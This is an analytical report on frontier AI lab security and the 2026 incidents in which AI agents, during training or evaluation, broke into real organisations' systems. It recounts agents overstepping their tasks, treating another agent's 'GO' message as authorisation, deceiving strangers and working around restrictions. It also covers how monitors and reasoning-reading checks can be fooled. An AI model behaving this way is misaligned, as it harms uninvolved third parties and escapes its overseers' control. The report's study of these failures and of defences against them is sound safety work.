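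Suppose a monitor misses 5 of every 100 attacks. If a second monitor misses attacks at the same rate but independently of the first, only 1 attack in 400 would get past both. If the second monitor is closely related to the first and misses four-fifths of the attacks the first one missed, 4 of every 100 would get past both, so adding it would provide little extra protection.

The July incident offers some evidence of this weakness. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took the message as authorisation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. A monitor with the same tendency could accept a false claim of permission in the records it was checking.

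But agents from the same models did not all behave alike. Some refused to join the attack, and one objected when another proposed e-mailing the owner of a dataset. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. A separate copy of a model, clearly instructed to look for misconduct, may therefore catch what an agent focused on a task ignores.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also be misled. Forlini points out that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. If a lab punishes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write more innocent reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity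 help because they do not rely on written reasoning, although they may also miss things.

A lab can make shared faults less likely by mixing different kinds of defence. It could use another developer's open-weight model as one of the monitors, running it on the lab's own computers so that no research leaks out. That model might be months behind the agents it watches, but it would probably make different mistakes. Fixed network limits also help because an agent cannot get past a firewall by persuasion. Models could do most of the searching and sorting, while people and simple mechanisms keep control of access and shutdown. OpenAI's current design is fairly close to this, and its plan to let models drive most security work would be safer if it kept that division.

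### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can examine OpenAI's models more easily than its security. The AI Security Institute measured Astra's abilities without relying on OpenAI's own tests. METR and Redwood Research had access to records of the July incident. Before they published their count of the attacking agents, the public believed there were only one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike also checked key findings, but it was advising OpenAI.

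These reviews covered the incident but not the systems OpenAI built afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell how much training the two-week pause covered, whether every job that needs monitoring has it, or how often staff have used the 30-minute rule. In August OpenAI said it was still working towards full coverage of models with tools. It also mentioned "great cost and delays" but gave no total for either.

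Forlini wrote on 18 August that, without more detail about the attack, it was hard to judge whether the new measures were adequate. OpenAI's technical report eight days later supplied much of that detail, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed. By then, 15 state attorneys general had asked for more information and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

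OpenAI could reveal more without helping an attacker by publishing how many critical alerts it had each month, how many its staff cleared within 30 minutes, and how long the remaining runs stayed paused. An outside tester could also arrange a drill in which an agent attempts a harmless but forbidden action, preferably on a weekend and without telling staff when. The tester would measure how long it took for someone to stop the run, and repeat the drill with each new model.

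## Suppliers and outside testers: breaches beyond the lab's own walls

Outside testers need some access to a lab's models or systems, and so do many of the lab's contractors and software suppliers. An attacker can exploit that access by breaking into one of these companies instead of the lab. A model can also cause harm while a partner is testing it, because it may reach the systems of people unconnected to either organisation. The lab's security boundary therefore includes every place where someone can use its models or read its data, and every place where its models can act, though its own security team runs only some of these places.

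### A contractor's login

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations. A small group from a private online forum gained access the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), following up a Bloomberg report. The group used the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described the forum as a Discord chat. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, so the group had access to the model for about two weeks.

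Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. The claim that they used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity, comes only from one unnamed person. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, wrote in its bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had reported revoking the access and had no other concerns about access control.

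Nobody has suggested that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could stop the group from using the model by ending its access. But the protections around the weights did not help keep the group out, because an egress limit lets a model's answers through by design and two-party authorisation covers copying the model, not querying it. Anthropic had held the model back because of what it could do, so it needed to prevent unauthorised use as well as theft of the weights.

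Misuse of a tester's account is also hard to spot. A contractor who evaluates a model may spend all day sending it strange or dangerous-looking requests, so legitimate work can show the usual signs of abuse. A lab could make a contractor's credentials much less useful to anyone else by accepting them only from the contractor's own machines, much as Anthropic did for sensitive operations inside the company.

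### Business software as a way in

In October the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) links Cathedral to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk.

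The agents found paths into systems for sales, human resources and IT, as Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. The two companies broadly agree on what they reached:

| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Some customer contact and account details | Customers' conversations with Claude |
| Meeting notes and Slack messages | Source code |
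| Details of pay and job offers | Model weights |

Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

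Anthropic seems right that its most sensitive assets were safe, which is some evidence that it had separated them from its office systems. But the data Cathedral reached would still be useful to a spy. Internal messages can contain algorithmic insights, as they did in the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, and pay records could help a foreign state's recruiter decide whom to approach. Both companies also had reasons to describe the event as they did, since Cathedral sells security work and Anthropic had customers to reassure.

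The argument about rules is harder to settle, partly because a supplier's product was involved. A lab can invite researchers to attack its own systems, but it usually cannot authorize attacks on somebody else's software. A bug bounty may therefore leave out the route a real intruder would choose. RAND's experts already thought this route quite feasible for criminal gangs in 2024, before AI agents could carry out most of an attack. A lab that wants to know how exposed it is could negotiate testing rights when it buys the software, to avoid later disputes about permission.

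### Tests on a network that was not closed

Labs hire outside firms to test models for dangerous abilities because those firms offer more varied tests and an independent opinion. Irregular, a security company, builds some of Anthropic's hacking tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation.

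Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open. When the models came across real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another incident affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company uninvolved in the test.

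Anthropic attributes the open connection both to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. If Irregular had set up a machine wrongly, better checking on its part might have been enough. But if the two companies had different ideas of what the environment was supposed to be, each could have done its part correctly and the test would still have been unsafe. In either case, someone could have found the problem beforehand by trying to reach the internet from inside the test.

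Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for most of what happened, because the models had been told to break into systems and given false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. A newer research model stopped when it realised this, but three incidents are too few to show a trend.

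Anthropic's first search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which the company discovered while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR in August. These tests contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, roughly 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

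The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, though it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the labs were showing off in their disclosures. The fourth incident makes this less likely in Anthropic's case, because a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to admit that it had overlooked an attack for seven months and then missed it again in a search.

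Much less is public about Meta. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, mentions a separate incident in which a testing environment accidentally gave Meta's models access to real systems. The article says that misconfigurations at Irregular let models onto the internet during some evaluations, but does not specify which ones. It gives no date, victim or damage for Meta's case, so it shows little more than that the problem was not confined to two labs.

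### The government tester's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an incident of its own a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Unlike Anthropic and Irregular, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. Both choices were common in such tests.

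On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute's *Incident Report* says staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise, across seven models, and found that agents had taken action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions. In the most serious case, a volunteer on a software project rejected what an agent had submitted.

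Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 were among the ten, as was one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable estimates of each model's rate, because the runs were not independent (some agents used what an earlier agent had left behind) and most of the activity came from a single agent.

The institute names several causes. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Some tasks were set up so badly that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed by the intended route, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the task was set up correctly. General network monitoring caught the problem, and nobody had built a system to watch the test itself. The underlying problem was an old judgment, made with earlier models, that internet access was an acceptable risk. The institute admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough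 as capabilities advanced".

That admission probably applies to most testers. Suppose a model oversteps its task in one run out of 1,000. A test with 122 independent runs then has about an 11 per cent chance of producing an incident, which a busy team might accept. If the next model oversteps in one run out of 100, the chance rises to 71 per cent. Because the test, the network and the staff haven't changed, the team won't notice that its old decision no longer holds unless it has a reason to review it.

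### How the institute rebuilt its tests

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would restart them.

| Part of the test | At the time of the incident | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open during this exercise | Staff have to justify it, and detailed network controls restrict it |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, which raised an alert after the fact | Monitoring of each test as it runs, able to flag or block actions |
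| Design | Depended partly on the model staying within its task | Assumes the model may not, and limits in advance what it could do |

The institute dealt with internet access first. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, but not in the hacking exercises, where an open connection was most dangerous. Staff now have to justify access each time, which should prompt them to reconsider the risk whenever they test a new model, as long as they don't just copy the last justification.

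The agents' activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Real-time monitoring addresses this delay. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. A monitor that can block an action is better than one that only reports it, because a message sent to a stranger cannot be taken back.

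The third change is that test writers now check that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task as intended. This takes little effort and removes one of the pressures that seem to push agents towards cheating, as in OpenAI's tests.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that all three changes were in place. Several of the institute's teams had worked on them with support from the NCSC, and had also changed how the institute decides about risk during tests. The institute called this the first phase of the work and was ready to resume most of its evaluations. In August it had promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and had begun discussing an outside review with METR.

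The rebuild took about nine weeks. During that time OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical cyber ability, which is when a government would most want an independent opinion. Pausing testing therefore creates a risk that pausing training does not, because labs can keep developing models while the tester can't test them. The setup error in the institute's later test of Astra suggests that even a tester that has just overhauled its methods will sometimes configure a test wrongly.

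### Anthropic switches off the internet

In July, Anthropic promised better monitoring and stronger containment but did not commit to fully isolated tests, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. On 9 October, it went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

A new group of cases changed its mind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes them as much less severe than the earlier ones. Claude had done things it should not have on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction that kept it from finishing a task. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

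The detailed cases came from ordinary work such as web searches, filling in forms and collecting data, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Stricter rules for hacking tests would not have covered any of these cases. The suspension is to last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures work.

Unlike the institute's method, Anthropic's does not require staff to judge which tests are dangerous. That was an advantage for a company that had recently failed to identify all its tests with an internet connection. But Anthropic gives up more than the institute does, because its customers use Claude on the live web every day. If it tests Claude only on closed networks, it may not see some faults until a customer does. Read literally, the suspension also does not cover tests that partners run on their own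 systems or everyday use of Claude by Anthropic's staff, although some of the October cases came from internal use.

Neither organisation has shown that its approach works. The institute's approach is easier to maintain for years. Anthropic's makes more sense as an emergency measure, because a mistake in one test cannot reach anybody if the whole network is closed.

### How realistic does a test have to be?

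Lahav has argued that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, possibly including the internet. He told Bloomberg that a tester has to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". If a test is too artificial, a lab may conclude that a model is harmless and release it with weak safeguards. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, took the opposite view in CRN's article. He thinks air-gapping is now necessary because agents will look for flaws that let them jump to the next system.

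Lahav's concern is valid, even though his company sells realistic tests and had just been involved in several that went wrong. A sealed network can lack the tools an attacker would use. It may also give the model a clue that its surroundings are fake, and the test then measures how the model behaves when it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

The two sides disagree more than they need to, because testers use the internet for different purposes. The institute opened its connection largely so that agents could download software. A tester can copy that software onto a closed network in advance, or supply it through a service with no route to the outside, and lose very little realism. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared download service that had such a route. Simulating a company takes more effort, but a good simulation, such as the institute's Zero Energy, can still distinguish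 a weaker model from a stronger one.

Testers can hardly simulate how real strangers behave, such as whether a volunteer programmer will believe a lie. But strangers have not agreed to take part, so tests that need them are the ones a lab has least right to run. Testers could instead recruit people who consent, as companies already do when they send fake phishing e-mails to their own staff. That leaves few reasons to test on the live internet, mainly to check how a model handles ordinary web tasks. For those tests, a lab could let the model read pages while blocking it from submitting anything.

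Prompts also have to describe the network accurately. Irregular's tests had an open connection, but the prompt described it as closed. This was worse than either closing the connection or telling the model it was open, because a model told that it can reach real systems at least has a reason to hold back. Anthropic thinks that defining the scope more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, but it does not rely on this because customers routinely give models vague tasks.

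### Who should notice, tell and answer

When two organisations share a system, each may assume the other is watching it. How long that assumption lasted varied widely across the 2026 cases.

| Event | Who controlled the access | Who seems to have noticed first | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic and a contractor | Someone who told Bloomberg | About two weeks |
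| Cathedral's intrusion | Anthropic and its software suppliers | Anthropic, for part of the activity | Not public |
| Irregular's tests | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic | Up to seven months |
| The institute's test | The institute | The institute | Up to three days |

The incident that took longest to discover happened where a lab and a tester shared control. The fastest known discovery came where a single organisation ran the test and its own security team watched the network. The division of labour is a plausible cause of the difference, but four cases cannot prove it. Labs could not rely on victims to notice the breaches. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that there may be other victims nobody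 knows about.

The organisation that runs the test environment should have the main duty to detect trouble, because it can see the network traffic and cut the connection. The lab should also check, because it knows the model best and usually has the transcripts. Before each test, the two could jointly run a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address, and refuse to start the test if the program succeeds. They would have to repeat this after any change to the environment or the model. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* similarly advises companies that buy AI products to ask suppliers how they restrict outside connections and which actions need a person's approval.

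Whoever finds a problem should tell the other organisation within hours. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July and had identified the three incidents by the next day, but it did not notify Irregular and the victims until the 27th, after a weekend. This is quick by most companies' standards, but a testing firm works for several labs and may be running the same faulty environment for another client in the meantime.

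The two organisations should also agree before the test begins which of them will be responsible for contacting victims. The institute did this part well. It told GitHub, the software platform its agents had used, before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users involved.

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to approach repairs, because a lab that assumes its partner will fail builds its own checks, but it is an incomplete account of who was at fault. Irregular also had a duty to know whether its environment was connected to the internet, and other labs need to know what it has changed. Irregular said it was investigating and would publish a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering,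 embedding malicious code*. A lab's apology should not replace that paper, especially when Irregular's evaluations help determine whether models are safe to release.

Both kinds of tester depend on the labs, which makes frank criticism difficult. A testing firm relies on them for its income. The institute does not, but it has no legal power to demand models and relies on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute still named the models that had misbehaved and admitted its own mistakes in the same report. The discovery of the January incident is a good argument for bringing in a third organisation such as METR. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it had to hand its records to somebody else.

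## What governments can supply and require

A private security team can hire testers and restrict access, but it needs a government to intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or check a job applicant against classified records. Governments can also compel a lab to take measures it would rather postpone. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, examines both government roles in the United States.

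The researchers compared US security programmes in other sectors, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. In early 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Relatively few interviewees worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking office. Because there was little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, the researchers could not establish which kind of programme works best, and their report is more useful for understanding how such programmes fail.

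### What labs lack

Mitch and colleagues say that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves but lack a shared standard. The developers' published frameworks draw on different technical standards and use different thresholds and controls. Like Nevo, Mitch and colleagues doubt that the market gives labs enough reason to pay for strong security.

RAND describes four ways to respond. The ratings below are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

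| Approach | Who it covers | Main pressure to comply | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and suspension | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Members of a consortium | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
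| Voluntary cooperation | Any willing lab | The market | Low | Low |

Under the strictest approach, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Labs training the largest models would need basic controls at roughly RAND's SL3, and would have to show they could keep state hackers away from the weights. They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A lab with a critical failing might get 30 days to fix it, and the regulator could suspend training. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would reach that cap, $400 million, after 78 days.

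Authorisation for federal use would close a gap without needing a new law. Federal agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developers do not have to apply the full set of controls to the systems they use to build those models.

Mitch and colleagues think government-led rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter rules if the danger is smaller. In 2025 they noted little precedent for a private AI company's security lapse causing significant harm to society. The Hugging Face attack is a modest precedent because the victim had no part in the test, and it strengthens the case for binding rules.

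### Help that a lab cannot easily buy

RAND gives voluntary cooperation its lowest rating for security, but it could give labs access to intelligence, government testers and vetting programmes. Governments can also investigate suppliers in ways a company cannot.

Threat intelligence mainly helps a security manager decide what to do first. Suppose a lab has 300 flaws waiting for repair, and an agency knows that foreign hackers are exploiting one of them, in a particular make of network switch. If the agency warns the manager, the manager can disconnect the switches that evening instead of getting to them next month. But if the warning is classified and only the manager has a security clearance, the engineers may not learn why the switches matter, and may not check whether an intruder is already inside. A short unclassified warning that names the product would often be more useful than a secret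 briefing.

Labs also have information that governments need. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) links the NSA's recent warning about encryption to disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Government vetting can draw on intelligence files that employers are not allowed to see, which would help a manager decide who gets the most sensitive access. The need for vetting is also a reason to keep that group small, because an agency could probably vet the 20 people whom RAND would allow to copy weights much faster than 2,000 researchers. If a check takes six months, a person hired to work on one model may be approved only in time for the next.

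A commercial testing firm can imitate a criminal gang, but it would struggle to imitate a state that has its own zero-days and agents who can break into buildings and recruit insiders. The NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, already test defence contractors' security for free, according to Mitch and colleagues. If government testers reached a lab's weights through the company that maintains the cooling system, the manager would know to spend the next million dollars on securing contractors' access instead of on another software monitor. However, an agency may want to keep its best methods secret for its own operations, and a manager who hears only that the lab failed cannot fix much. Under RAND's strictest approach, the regulator would also see the results, which could make labs less willing to help the testers.

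A lab can X-ray a sample of its chips, but it can't easily find out who controls a subcontractor abroad. If a government shared intelligence about the supplier, the lab could cancel an order before delivery. A government that buys a lot of computing equipment can also demand security features that a single lab couldn't persuade a manufacturer to add. Labs would benefit from these features slowly, though, because they can't quickly replace the chips they already have.

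### What the law already requires

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI security, so the main legal duties come from the European Union and California. In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act |
|---|---|---|
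| Coverage | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure; under the Code, a stated goal covering at least non-state outsiders and insiders | A framework describing how the company secures unreleased weights, which it must then follow |
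| Publication | A summary of the company's framework, where necessary | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Incident reports | Under the Code, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Within 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

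California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The European duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission start imposing fines on 2 August 2026. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws. But none of the three main bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

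The California law mostly holds a company to its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it. European regulators can ask whether the protection is adequate. The Code also covers insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes employees who can request access to the weights.

The Californian and European rules differ most on theft. In California, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a lab might not have to report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone. The European rule is better because it requires a report before anyone is hurt. A thief may keep a model for months before using it, and other labs could use that time to check for the same intruder.

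Neither set of deadlines helps much if a lab misunderstands its own alerts, because the time runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI became aware almost eight weeks after the first signs of trouble. A security manager therefore has to decide in advance who can declare an incident and who will preserve the evidence. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and the July attack was both kinds of incident.

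Models that a company never releases are another difficulty. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample that companies can adapt, includes separate risk reports on internal use. OpenAI's framework for complying with the two laws covers models it has deployed externally, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight. Reports on internal use should cover models like the research model that caused most of July's damage.

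California's fines are small for a frontier lab. At the prices assumed earlier, a $1 million fine equals the cost of leaving 10,000 chips idle for about 33 hours. A lab that compared only those two figures might keep a doubtful training run going, although the harm to its reputation from a public violation would probably be much greater than the fine.

### The proposals of late 2026

Pressure for a federal law grew after the summer's incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell made similar demands in October and added that independent testing should be continuous (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

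Two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also called for common standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. OpenAI would itself be subject to such standards. It knows better than most legislators what a control costs to run, but it would also gain from rules that match the systems it has already built.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November with no named author or organisation, is more specific. It proposes a common hazard scale for AI models, based on the US Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and health authorities' biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards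 for each. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards while a model is still being built. Military AI would face further requirements, including independent testing before use. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk could face civil liability.

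The hazard scale would fill a gap in RAND's security levels by specifying which models need which protection. A shared scale would also make it harder for a company to reword a threshold after its model had crossed it. Placing a model on the scale would still be difficult, because a federal agency's tests could be as inconclusive as Anthropic's.

In early December, Congress had three serious bills to consider. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

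| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, more than a year after the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for automated AI research.

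### Rules that go out of date

Detailed rules are easier to enforce because an inspector can see whether a lab has a particular control. But the control may stop working, and governments are often slow to notice. The US Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, according to Mitch and colleagues. Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023.

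Compute thresholds go out of date too. RAND's strictest approach would initially sort labs by the computing power they use for training, with the toughest rules above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today. If better algorithms kept halving that number every eight months, as they did for language models up to 2023, a lab could train an equally capable model two years later with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That model would fall into the middle tier, where a lab needs only baseline controls and yearly audits. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly, or base it on what models can do.

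Repair deadlines can also be too long. RAND's example of 30 days for a critical failing might suit an office network, but OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of a repair. A rule for systems that run such agents should require the lab to stop the activity first, and then allow time for the repair.

A broad duty, such as the duty of care that the September Senate draft would have created, lasts longer because it names a result and leaves the method to the lab. But a manager cannot tell in advance whether a court would consider a 30-minute alert careful enough, and might find out only after somebody has been harmed. Two inspectors may also disagree about what is adequate.

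Governments cannot rely on companies to certify their own security. The US Defense Department once let contractors do so, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic measures such as multifactor login. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers found that some of the scanners used to certify payment systems missed known flaws, so businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

A sensible compromise is for the law to set the goal, by naming the attackers a lab must stop, and for a technical body to revise the controls. That body would review its list of controls at least twice a year and after any serious incident. A lab could use a different control if it proved that the replacement worked as well, which the payment card industry already allows.

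Resident examiners could make this practical, because they would see a new cluster or model before the next annual audit. There are also few frontier AI companies to watch. The US office that enforces health privacy rules was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, while 60 examiners would be enough to give six AI labs ten each.

But examiners who spend years with the same engineers may become too sympathetic to them. A scenario by ARI partly addresses this by adding a separate team of visiting specialists, who test the same kind of risk at every lab. In the scenario, a company notifies the government 45 days before it deploys a model internally, and by then the resident examiners have known about the model for months. If this rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to notify the government by 10 January 2026. Early warning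 helps, but the resident examiners would also need the power to stop a run, because agents can attack during training or testing, before any internal deployment.

There may not be enough qualified people to do all this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected in June that an earlier proposal relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. The White House has nevertheless told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. With so little time, some labs may hire whoever is available, and their audits could meet the deadline without testing much.

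### The case against state involvement

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American labs while competitors in China face fewer restrictions. Such rules could also keep small companies out of the market, because start-ups rarely have a security team that can write plans for a regulator. Tiering the rules by risk would exempt most small companies from the strict requirements, but a small company that cheaply trained a highly dangerous model would still have to meet them, and should.

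Different state rules also add costs. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaces the differing state laws. ARI and its allies want a federal minimum that states can exceed. A single form and deadline for reporting incidents would save security teams effort in an emergency, and Congress could set both without preventing states from demanding stronger protection.

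The more serious objection is that regulation could give a government secret control over a powerful technology. Under RAND's strictest approach, a board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would oversee major enforcement decisions, and the regulator could halt training. A president could use this power to punish a company for its politics or obtain favours from it, while claiming the evidence was classified. The unsigned November framework would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. That limit would offer little protection unless a company could challenge an order before a judge allowed to see the secret evidence.

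Secrecy remains a problem if governments leave security to the companies, because the companies decide what to disclose about their own failures. A regulator could improve on this if it had to publish its findings. The US nuclear regulator posts its enforcement actions online, and an AI regulator could do the same once the lab had fixed the weakness that led to the action. It could also publish how often it halted training and how often courts overturned its orders, which would make political misuse of its powers easier to detect.

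Government access also creates a security risk. Examiners with full access to several labs would be valuable targets for foreign spies, and so would an office that kept every lab's security plan. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The labs' two-party rules and access logs should apply to examiners too. The regulator could also leave detailed plans at each lab and read them there, so one break-in at the regulator would not expose every lab's plan.
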